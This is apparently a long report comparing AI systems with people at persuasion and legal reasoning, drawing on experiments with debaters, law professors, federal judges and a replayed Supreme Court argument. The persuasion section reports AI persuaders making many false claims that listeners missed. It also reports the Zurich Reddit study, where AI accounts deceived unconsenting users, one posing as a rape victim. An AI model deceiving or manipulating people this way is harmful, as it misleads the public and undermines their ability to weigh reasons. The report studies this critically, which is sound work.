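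Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the differences between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether they thought the persuader had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants would have had trouble telling which were which.

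Human persuaders did not make up for their lack of volume with warmth. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or attentive questions rather than facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, a typed chat with a stranger gives people very little opportunity to be charming.

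### What is left after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those from the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 rated the same proposals once more, between five and ten months after their conversations. Most of the effect had gone:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
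| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The human figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI figure was small but distinguishable from zero, and the AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants did not give detectably more when offered a new £1 four and a half months later, whichever persuader they had met. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results.

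The decay matters more the longer someone waits to decide after the conversation. A person who votes an hour later is still under nearly the full effect, but most of it is gone by the following spring. An AI could talk to the same person every week, and many people already use chatbots that often. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or just annoy people.

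A concern with all such research is that participants were just being polite to the experimenter. The small lasting effect is also evidence against this, because people are unlikely to keep up a pretense for ten months out of politeness.

### From a typed chat to "cannot be out-talked"

Altman's 2023 forecast of superhuman persuasion looks right for typed conversations about policy. The claim that nobody can out-talk an AI is much broader, and the experiments differ from most real arguments in ways that probably favoured the AI.

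A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds is producing about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. In spoken conversation, the human's output would therefore rise about fourfold, and the AI would have to slow down to a pace that a listener could follow. If the AI led because it produced more words, much of that lead should disappear. This is an inference, as Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. They do cite research finding that political videos persuade only slightly better than the same message in text, and that adding sympathetic listening to a video call didn't help. Any gain from speaking would therefore have to come more from speed than from a human face and voice.

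The typing rules also hurt the humans. The website disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Persuaders also could not start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker would have prepared answers to paste in and could send 300 words as quickly as the AI. The debaters had done about eight hours of research but had to retype anything they used from it.

Participants also did not know their persuaders, and a sister or doctor starts with an advantage that a stranger lacks. They had volunteered for paid research, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside a study will give a stranger 14 minutes of attention.

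In one experiment, researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies to people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users put forward an opinion and give credit to whoever changes it. Linch reports that the AI accounts did better than 98% of real users. The accounts also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets round that process by deceiving them. The Reddit accounts did both, so their success is poor evidence of skill in honest argument, though this distinction may be less reassuring to people worried about what AI could do to the public.

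Tadepalli argues that powerful AI persuasion is not visible outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same models, and concludes that skill in a study does not carry over to the world. Linch also gives real-world effects more weight than experiments, and places AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional persuader. However, Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including building relationships, capturing the public's attention and even founding ideologies, so an AI could be mediocre by that definition and still be more persuasive than a debating champion in a text chat.

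Weak real-world effects are also better evidence of how many people AI reaches than of how well it persuades them, since most people never have a long argument with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that the audience size of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness. A controlled experiment is a better test of the claim that nobody can out-talk AI, because that claim is about what happens once someone is listening.

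The most important thing the study lacked was an opponent for the AI. Participants could disagree with the AI, but few of them were experts on the policy, and nobody had the job of pointing out which of its 37 claims were wrong, as the opposing side does in an election or a lawsuit.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 typed debates in which the two sides replied to each other. The topics were how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were thirteen computer science students and nine AI set-ups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Thirty-six of the debates were between a student and an AI, and most of the rest were between two AIs.

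The researchers then ranked all 22 debaters in two ways. For the first ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and picked the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI set-ups finished above all thirteen students. The second ranking used formal rules, under which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Students took five of the top ten places, including first. The two rankings agreed only moderately. Some debaters placed almost the same in both, but the winner under the rules was fifteenth with the readers, and the readers' favourite student was twentieth under the rules.

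Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that language models sound better than they argue. That may be true, but the second ranking is weak support for it. Each AI decided whether it had lost, so a model that conceded readily would lose more debates than one that rarely conceded but had worse arguments. A debater who never conceded could not lose under these rules. The study also used few debaters and did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

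The readers' verdict is more reliable, and it suggests that an AI can still look more persuasive when an opponent replies. But the opponents were students, some of whom said they were unsure how left-wing and right-wing positions differ, and the models were old by 2026. The readers also compared speakers from different debates, without saying who had won either debate.

Hearing a good enough opposing argument does seem to protect listeners from being misled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people judged technical claims more accurately after two copies of an AI had argued opposite sides, with 58% correct instead of 41%, but no more accurately after a single AI had argued alone. Participants in the persuasion experiments also heard from only one AI, with no opponent. A skilled human opponent might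 have sharply reduced the AI's effect, or might have struggled to rebut six false claims before the AI made six more.

None of these studies had a current model debate an expert in front of an audience, as IBM did with a far weaker machine in 2019. Judges are a different kind of audience because they have to give reasons for their decisions.

### The claim that human persuasion is near a ceiling

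The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction applied particularly to teams of people and to people using simple automated tools.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that people are already close to the limit of performance in some tasks. In chess, by contrast, a player can look only so many moves ahead, so a faster machine wins easily. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, calls this a computational limit and holds that most tasks are not like chess. In other tasks, the limit lies in the task itself, and extra computing power helps little. Persuasion could plausibly be one of these. Listeners have their own interests and loyalties, and once a competent person has put the case to them, there may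 be little more anyone could say.

Before the AI results, the human scores might have looked like good evidence that everyone was near the same limit on persuasiveness. World-class debaters with weeks to prepare beat random members of the public by only 3.6 points, and coaching added almost nothing. People within each group also differed very little in how persuasive they were, and the researchers detected no differences among the elite debaters.

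The AI then outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points. In typed conversations, at least, the limit on persuasion was therefore a human one, due in good part to typing speed. People had scored similarly because they shared this limit. The same reasoning weakens a broader argument for scepticism, that history offers no convincing example of a person with extraordinary powers of persuasion. If all people face the same bottleneck, we would expect to find no such person whether or not a machine could do better.

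A weaker version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. When the AI wrote at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, which fits the idea that there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be in 50 words. They also argued that speed seldom matters outside constrained settings, and a 14-minute chat in which nobody may paste prepared text is fairly constrained. They could fairly reply that real persuasion takes months, which gives the slower side plenty of time to catch up. But people now conduct much of their lives in chat windows, so speed may still matter there.

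Their prediction itself is narrower than the argument for it, and so far it has escaped a direct test. A critical essay of May 2026, *AI is not normal technology*, declared that it was "already being falsified" and cited the GPT-4 debates as evidence. Those debates measured opinions and the human side had no special training, so they don't bear on the prediction as worded. The essay also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Such cases do involve terrible harm to the person concerned, but they cannot show how an AI compares with a trained human. The later and much better experiments come closer, though each covers a different part of it:

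| Condition in the prediction | Hackenburg and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The human persuaders are trained | Yes, debaters and canvassers | No, paid members of the public |
| They work in teams or with tools | No, each worked alone | No |
| The listener has to act | Only in the donation experiment | Yes, by answering a quiz question |
| The action is against the listener's interest | Doubtful, since it was a small gift to charity | Yes when the persuader pushed a wrong answer, which cost the quiz taker money |

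A gift to Save the Children leaves the giver with less money, but many people are glad to have given, so it would be odd to say the gift went against their self-interest. The quiz fits the prediction better, because Liu and colleagues found that people who followed the AI's misleading advice earned less than they would have otherwise. But they believed they were choosing the right answer. The prediction's wording covers both tricking someone into a costly mistake and getting them to do something they know is bad for them, though these are different achievements.

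The condition about tools raises a further difficulty if the tools include a language model, because the comparison is then between an AI and a person who has one. *AI is not normal technology* objects that every improvement in AI would then count as an improvement in the human. The objection is fair, but the prediction is still testable, because an experiment could measure whether the person adds anything to what the AI does alone. Chess players asked the same question about people playing with computers, until the people no longer added anything. The debaters could train with an AI but had to debate the participant without it.

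A full test would compare an AI working alone with teams of experienced salespeople or negotiators who could also use AI. Both sides would try to persuade people to do something that really hurt them. Researchers can run such a test when participants stand to lose only pennies, as in the quiz, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one in which they could lose their savings.

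## How AI compares with lawyers, law professors and judges in legal reasoning

Legal reasoning means identifying the legal question in a dispute, finding the rule that governs it and applying that rule to the facts. On short written problems, AI systems did about as well as the best law professors in a blind comparison, and they followed the law more consistently than federal judges in an experiment. It is less clear how well they do when the law calls for judgment, partly because experts disagree about the right answer.

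### A dispute over floor tiles

Suppose a café owner hires a builder to tile a floor for $8,000, in time for an opening in three weeks. The contract names a brand of tile. That brand has a six-week wait, so the builder lays another brand of the same colour and quality without asking, and finishes on schedule. When the owner finds out, she refuses to pay the last $3,000 and demands a new floor, which would cost $9,000.

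A lawyer begins by finding the issue. The builder plainly broke the contract, so the issue is how much the owner should get in damages. The owner wants the cost of a new floor, while the builder would offer the difference in value between the two floors, which is about zero.

In American contract law, a builder who has substantially performed can usually collect the contract price, less compensation for whatever is wrong. This is normally the cost of fixing the work, but if that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the customer gets only the loss in value.

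The lawyer applies the rule by matching its terms to the facts. The floor is finished and sound, so the builder has arguably substantially performed the contract. Spending $9,000 to replace good tiles with equally good ones looks out of proportion, which suggests the owner should pay the $3,000.

The lawyer then looks for an earlier case to support this conclusion. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 decision by New York's highest court, the contract for a country house named a brand of pipe. The builder used other brands of the same quality, and most of the pipe was enclosed in finished walls. The court let him collect the unpaid balance. The café dispute also involves a named brand, a substitute of equal quality and an expensive replacement.

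But Judge Benjamin Cardozo treated the mistake about the pipe as innocent and wrote that a builder who departs from a contract wilfully can't expect the same mercy. The café's builder knew about the switch. The owner's lawyer would call that wilful, since the builder could have phoned her. The builder's lawyer would answer that his client acted in good faith to save her opening date. Both arguments are competent. The judges in the 1921 case split four to three, even though its facts were more favorable to the builder.

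Much of the difficulty comes from the difference between rules and standards. A rule sets fixed conditions. If the contract had required complaints within 14 days and the owner had complained on day 20, she would clearly have been late. A standard uses a word such as "reasonable" or "substantial" and leaves a judge to decide whether the facts meet it. Researchers can usually mark an answer about a rule right or wrong, but they often have to ask experts to judge the reasoning in an answer about a standard.

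### What law professors preferred

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who had all taught first-year contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Half tested recall of cases, statutes and doctrine. The rest were hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts, as in the tile dispute, or questions about the policy behind a rule.

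Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but could consult the casebook. The professors then read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student, making 2,918 choices in total. They could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning.

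| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors, on average | Range among professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human-against-AI comparisons won | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% | 3.0% to 51.2% |
| Rate of answers flagged as harmful | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

The two AI systems together won 75.3% of their comparisons with professors, and their combined rate of harmful answers was 3.5%. When acting as judges, all 16 professors preferred the AI's answers more often than not. But the quality of the professors' own answers varied widely. The best of them won about half the time against AI, and at least one had fewer harmful answers than either system. A student would usually do worse with a randomly chosen professor than with the AI, but about as well if they could pick the best one.

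Salinas and colleagues also ranked all the competitors with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from the results of paired comparisons, assuming neither side has any other advantage. On the model's scale, a competitor that beats another 75% of the time has a skill score about 1.1 higher. Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, though Gemini's small lead over that professor could be due to chance.

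Memory alone can't easily explain the result. Gemini won 74% of the comparisons on hypotheticals, close to the 77% it won on recall of cases and statutes. If it had been repeating what it had read, its lead should have shrunk more when the facts were new. Access to the casebook made no visible difference, even on questions whose answers were in it.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation for the AI's wins. Longer answers tended to win, although the researchers had told the AI to keep to the professors' typical length. The AI won more often than the researchers estimated it would based on the length, structure and other measurable features of its answers. However, they measured these features by counting words and sentence patterns, which could miss much of what makes writing appealing.

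Lawyers give work lower ratings when they think AI produced it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the correctness of the same documents under different labels. The average rating was 4.69 when the label said a person had written the documents and 4.21 when it said AI had. The AI would probably have won less often if the Stanford professors had known which answers were its own.

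Some evidence also suggests that choosing the better of two answers is a sound way to grade legal work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys assessed answers at three levels of quality. The attorneys ranked the levels almost perfectly when they chose between pairs of answers, but their checklist scores barely ranked them correctly. However, the better answers in this experiment were better in every respect. If one answer misses an issue that the other spots, a checklist may catch the omission when a reader comparing the two does not.

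The main weakness of the Stanford study is that the researchers asked the professors not to look anything up, and the professors aimed to write each answer in three minutes or less. A typical answer was about 90 words, so typing would have taken most of that time. As in the persuasion experiments, these conditions favoured whichever side could produce good text fastest. The professors might have written much better answers with more time and access to a library.

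The task was also a teaching task, and a professor is right to pick the clearer of two answers for a first-year student who needs a clear account of the law. The café owner, by contrast, needs to know whether she would win, what evidence would help and whether $3,000 is worth a lawsuit. The professors also didn't have to take a position that an opponent would attack. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can explain basic contract law and apply it to short hypotheticals, but weak evidence about advice on a real dispute.

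The AI systems in the blind comparison date from 2025. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used another AI model, Llama 4 Maverick, to do the judging, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors about as well as the most representative professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI model ranked above the professors' average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

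The newer rankings deserve less weight because AI graders can make errors that human graders don't. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave them far higher scores than the human examiners did, especially for their logic and use of legal provisions. Maverick passed a check that GPT-4o would have failed, but the check used older answers than the ones Maverick later ranked.

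### Exams and benchmarks

For years, the best-known evidence about AI and law was OpenAI's March 2023 report that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez re-examined the figure in 2024 and found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He compared the same GPT-4 answers with other groups and estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. Among people who passed, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

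GPT-4 is several generations old, so Martínez's percentiles have little bearing on current systems. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) raises a more lasting objection, that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". An exam supplies only the relevant facts. In the tile dispute, a lawyer would first have to ask whether the builder knew about the switch.

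LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks, has a different problem: the leading models score only a few points higher than some older or cheaper ones. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, about four points behind the leader. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which costs about a hundredth as much as the leader, scored 84.28%.

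A benchmark that gives such similar scores to models of very different ages and prices can now barely distinguish between them. Models may be getting the same hard questions wrong, or some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible readings of ambiguous questions. Either way, the similar scores don't show that the models' legal ability has levelled off at 88%. The table also has no human score, so it can't show how AI compares with lawyers. The same company included practising lawyers in a separate test of legal research in October 2025, and the AI products scored somewhat higher overall.

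*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, December 2025), a benchmark of 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, seems to show the opposite. Six legal professionals averaged about 88%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 65%. The gap was widest on applying the law, where the professionals scored 89% and the model about 46%.

The twelve models that *LexGenius* tested were weak even for 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out that January, and eight of the others had nine billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a good home computer. The two OpenAI models were the cheaper "mini" and "nano" versions. *LexGenius* is decent evidence that small models lagged far behind lawyers on Chinese law, but it didn't test any of the leading systems of its time, let alone those of late 2026.

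### Judges against a model that follows precedent

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested AI systems on cases that judges had decided in earlier experiments, rather than on exam questions, which normally have an answer key. Each experiment changed a few facts between versions of a case to show which ones affected the decision.

The first study in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided. A court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the appeal concerned whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some participants received an earlier decision that required such proof, and others received one that did not. The description of the defendant also varied, so that he either regretted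 the violence and later worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, as did about 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. When the precedent was the same but the defendant was unsympathetic, all the judges upheld it. No judge mentioned sympathy as a reason, and defendants' later regrets have little to do with whether they aided a crime.

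Three judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, an error rate of about 10%. GPT-4o never did this. But the judges had only an hour for a case whose trial judgment was well over 100,000 words long. GPT-4o had no time limit, though it had to work from summaries because the documents were too long for it.

The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each version had only about eight. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. The result is more convincing because Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 repeats, the AI's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

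### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges who had decided the same car accident case for an earlier study. A passenger was severely injured, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

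Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where the rule was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in an imaginary South Dakota court, where they had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties had lived. The accident always happened in a different state, so the rule and the standard gave opposite results.

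GPT-5 chose the law that the researchers counted as correct in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. But the published percentages also make it possible to work out how many judges were in each group, and the groups were very uneven:

| Law that the court had to apply | Judges who chose the expected state's law | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|
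| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Most of the judges' supposed errors therefore occurred under the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that all of these were errors. South Dakota's test considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. The official commentary describes the parties' shared home state only as "likely" to be the right choice. A judge who gave more weight to the accident, the hospital treatment and the car hire in Kansas may just have weighed the factors differently. The Wyoming figures are better evidence of error, but they come from only 13 judges.

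Judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied Kansas law, which imposed it, in 31% of cases, when the expected share was 46%. Under the South Dakota standard, when the expected answer was Kansas law, 18% of judges chose it if the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, and 33% if the driver was. When the expected answer was Nebraska law, 54% and 75% chose it, respectively. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages, and that a vague standard let them avoid doing so.

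Some judges got the facts wrong, most often the state where the passenger lived. They had only 50 minutes and, unlike in a real case, no clerks or colleagues to catch such mistakes. The judges therefore probably performed worse in the experiment than they would in court.

GPT-5 probably didn't get its perfect score by having already read the answers. When shown the materials, it couldn't identify the study they came from, and more than once it wrongly attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. But Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked the newer AI systems in the Stanford study, followed the expected law in only 75% of runs. It may still be good at recognising a strong answer, but its lower score is another reason to be cautious about that ranking.

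The worst results show that a single percentage can be misleading. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, about the same as the judges, but it applied the law of the parties' home state every time. This made it right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so repeating a Wyoming case would not have corrected the error.

### Reasonableness and proportionality

Many legal standards offer much less guidance than the South Dakota standard, which came with factors and earlier cases to follow. Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel of Duke University asked people and chatbots what would be "reasonable" in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The chatbots' answers were generally similar to people's but varied less, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). In some cases the chatbots treated "reasonable" as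 if it were a fixed rule.

Less variation could make a tenant's case depend less on which judge hears it, but where people disagree about what is reasonable, it also hides the disagreement and may favour one group's view. The chatbots tended to agree more with older, white, male and college-educated respondents, and often gave companies and government agencies more leeway than individuals. Bias in a widely used model could affect every case in which people rely on it, which could be many more than a single biased judge hears.

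The European Court of Human Rights decides even harder questions. In free speech cases, it asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step, often called proportionality, means weighing the harm to the speaker against the reason for the restriction.

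In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent free-speech cases and asked GPT-5.4 to reason through the facts and predict each decision. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's in 22 of the cases. GPT-5.4 went through nearly all the required steps even without instructions, and it never cited a paragraph of the facts that didn't exist.

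GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the outcome in 77% to 82% of the 22 cases, depending on the instructions. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so predicting a violation every time would have been about as accurate. The students' ratings of GPT-5.4's reasoning had almost no relation to whether its predictions were correct.

In one case, a Turkish prison restricted the printouts and photocopies that people could send to a prisoner. The court accepted the restriction, partly because staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point and gave too much weight to a Turkish court's decision that a higher court had overturned. On one step, it also concluded only that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding against Turkey, when a court has to decide the question.

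Raina and colleagues call the model's analysis "substantively shallow". That seems a little harsh, since the students in their study rated the completeness of its steps at about 4 to 4.5 out of 5 on average. GPT-5.4 also never saw the parties' arguments, which contained some of the information the court relied on. With only 22 cases, one more correct prediction adds nearly five percentage points to its accuracy, so a moderately skilled forecaster could easily look no better than someone guessing the same outcome every time. No human lawyer tried to predict the same cases, so the study can't show whether one would have done better.

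### A better reasoner or a worse judge

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they apply the law whatever they think of the result, and realists if considerations such as fairness or policy also influence their decisions. GPT-5's decisions in the accident case were all formalist. Whether that makes it better than the judges depends on whether judges should also weigh things like fairness and policy.

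The argument for the model is that people need to know the law in advance. If a rule applies Kansas law to the accident, drivers and insurers can plan for the cap, and two passengers with the same injuries get the same amount. A judge who quietly avoids the cap also deprives the losing side of a fair chance to respond, because the written opinion gives another reason. In the war crimes experiment, nobody could have appealed on the basis of the judges' sympathy for the defendant, since none of them admitted to it.

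Posner and Saran mention a bail study that supports this view. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. A statistical model that made this prediction could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because it ignored matters that the statute told judges to ignore. But the model had a single, measurable task, and few legal disputes are like that.

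The argument for the judges' approach is that no legislature can foresee every situation, so someone has to prevent a sensible rule from producing an absurd result. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps like the one in the accident case. The Kansas court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges in the experiment had avoided applying the cap, so those judges may have noticed an injustice before the law changed.

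But when the Kansas court struck down the cap, it gave its reasons in public and everyone in Kansas benefited. A judge who instead picks Nebraska law to avoid the cap helps one plaintiff and leaves the cap in place for the next. A legal system could therefore have AI apply the rules strictly and leave people to change them openly. Posner and Saran suggest something similar for minor disputes decided by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the AI's decisions.

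Posner and Saran also argue more directly that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals. It decided the war crimes case much as the law students did, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than experienced professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at following precedent and worse at everything else the job requires. GPT-4o also didn't reason like a student. In their explanations, 63% of the students discussed policy, compared with 16% of the judges and none of GPT-4o's runs.

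GPT-4o also remained formalist when prompted to judge differently. Posner and Saran gave it a famous 1949 article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the fate of trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. The model plausibly predicted that some of these judges would free the sympathetic defendant in the war crimes case. But when told to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld his conviction every time.

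This could be a serious handicap for a practising lawyer. Clients pay to learn what a judge will probably do, which may not be what the rule requires. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote in each version of the war crimes case. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions and 17 in the other, whereas the share of real judges who voted to uphold it ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the defendant's character. A lawyer who relied on that forecast would have badly underestimated how much a client's remorse could sway the judges. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and Posner and Saran did not repeat this part of the study with newer ones.

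Some judges and scholars hope AI could make decisions more objective by providing evidence of what a legal text means to ordinary people. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. The accident experiment gives one reason to agree. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 read the same documents for Wyoming and gave opposite answers in every run, so whoever chose the model would have decided the case.

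### Volokh's test

In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by the opinions it writes, not by how it produces them. This approach doesn't require agreement about what judges are for. Expert readers would compare the AI's opinions with those of human judges, without knowing which were which. If the AI's were at least as persuasive, Volokh saw no reason in principle to refuse it the job.

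This is roughly how lawyers already assess human judges, whose thoughts they can't inspect either. It also avoids the question of whether a machine really understands the law. The Stanford study applied much the same test to law teachers, and the AI passed.

One objection to Volokh's test is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell which speakers were making false claims. Volokh's readers would be harder to fool because they would be experts, who can look up a citation and notice a missing issue. But expertise doesn't help much when both sides have good arguments. In the dispute over the pipes, Cardozo's opinion persuaded a majority of the court, but three judges dissented. A capable AI could write a convincing opinion for either result in the café case, and would pass the test whichever result it chose.

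An opinion can also leave out what decided the case. The judges' opinions never mentioned the defendant's character, and an AI's stated reasons may be no more complete. Raina and colleagues could see almost none of the extensive reasoning GPT-5.4 did before it answered the human rights questions.

Experiments like Posner and Saran's can detect some of these hidden influences by changing a fact that shouldn't matter and checking whether the decision changes. GPT-5 gave the same ruling whichever party was more sympathetic. This check is much easier to run on an AI than on a judge, because the same model can decide a case 25 times with no memory of earlier attempts, while a judge will remember having decided it.

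## Whether AI can argue a case in court

In the tests of legal reasoning, an AI answered written questions without interruption, but an advocate in court has to defend each answer to a judge and against an opponent. The little evidence available suggests that AI could already answer the questions in many appeals competently, but nobody has shown that it could run a trial. In the best-known attempts to bring AI into real hearings, the AI never got to answer a judge.

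### What appeals and trials demand

When a case reaches an appeal court, the trial court has usually settled the facts. Before the hearing, both sides file written arguments, called briefs, which the judges read. At the hearing, the advocate begins a short speech and the judges interrupt with questions. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues point out in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) that US Supreme Court justices may ask about anything in any brief and draw on earlier cases.

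Suppose the café owner in the dispute over floor tiles appeals, arguing that a builder who knowingly departs from a contract should lose his fee. A judge asks whether a builder who knowingly fits the wrong brand of light switch would lose his fee too. Her lawyer can say yes, which makes the rule sound absurd, or say no and explain within a few seconds why tiles are different.

At the trial, the facts would have been in dispute. The builder might have testified, without warning, that the owner had agreed to the new tiles over the phone. Her lawyer would have had to decide on the spot whether to object, since a party who stays silent at trial usually can't raise the objection on appeal. Asking the builder for his phone records might have exposed a lie or proved him right. If there was a jury, the lawyer would also have watched how the jurors reacted to his answer. Much of this depends on information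 that no document contains, so skill at answering appeal judges is weak evidence of skill at trial.

### A Supreme Court argument, replayed with an AI

In *Automating oral argument*, the Supreme Court advocate Adam Unikowsky describes testing an AI in 2025 on *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued in October 2024 and won by five votes to four the following February. His clients, people in Alabama, wanted to sue over delays in handling their unemployment claims. Alabama's courts had told them to finish the state's claims process first.

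He gave Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, the briefs, the main precedents and some tips on advocacy, then asked it to answer the questions the justices had asked him. An AI voice read the answers aloud, and he spliced them into the court's recording, so the result sounds like the justices questioning the model.

Unikowsky concluded that an AI would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate and would soon surpass the best, if it hadn't already. He found Claude's answers clear and responsive, and some contained arguments he hadn't thought of. Claude misunderstood a few questions, as people also do. His opinion deserves some weight because he knows the job and has little to gain from telling clients that a machine can do it. But he was also advocating for AI to be allowed in court, and his experiment was more a demonstration than a test.

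The biggest limitation of Unikowsky's experiment is that he fixed the questions in advance. In a real hearing, a justice who hears a weak answer presses the point. Here, Claude got the questions that had followed Unikowsky's own answers, regardless of what it said. Unikowsky left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, but a live justice would have asked something new at those points. The experiment therefore shows how good Claude's first answers were, but not whether it could defend them.

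One of Unikowsky's examples shows why the follow-up matters. To demonstrate Claude's speed, he asked it for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, so Claude gave three only when he insisted. He doubts he could have done better in six hours.

The answer is fluent but would have invited trouble. Its first point was that the amendment gives states a power over alcohol that federal law can't override, which sounds more like an argument for Alabama. Its second was that Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute at issue, "explicitly overrides state procedural rules". The statute doesn't mention state procedural rules, and the two sides were arguing about how far it displaces them. A justice could have exposed the error by asking where the text says this. Claude's first instinct, that the amendment was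 irrelevant, was better advocacy. Unikowsky admits that the question was silly, which a good advocate has to be able to recognise.

The experiment also covered only one case, and Unikowsky marked the answers himself, knowing which were his. No judge scored either performance. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, after the transcript and the decision had become public, so Claude may have learned in training which arguments had won. A fairer test would use an undecided case and have retired judges question both advocates live, with the same synthetic voice reading out both advocates' answers.

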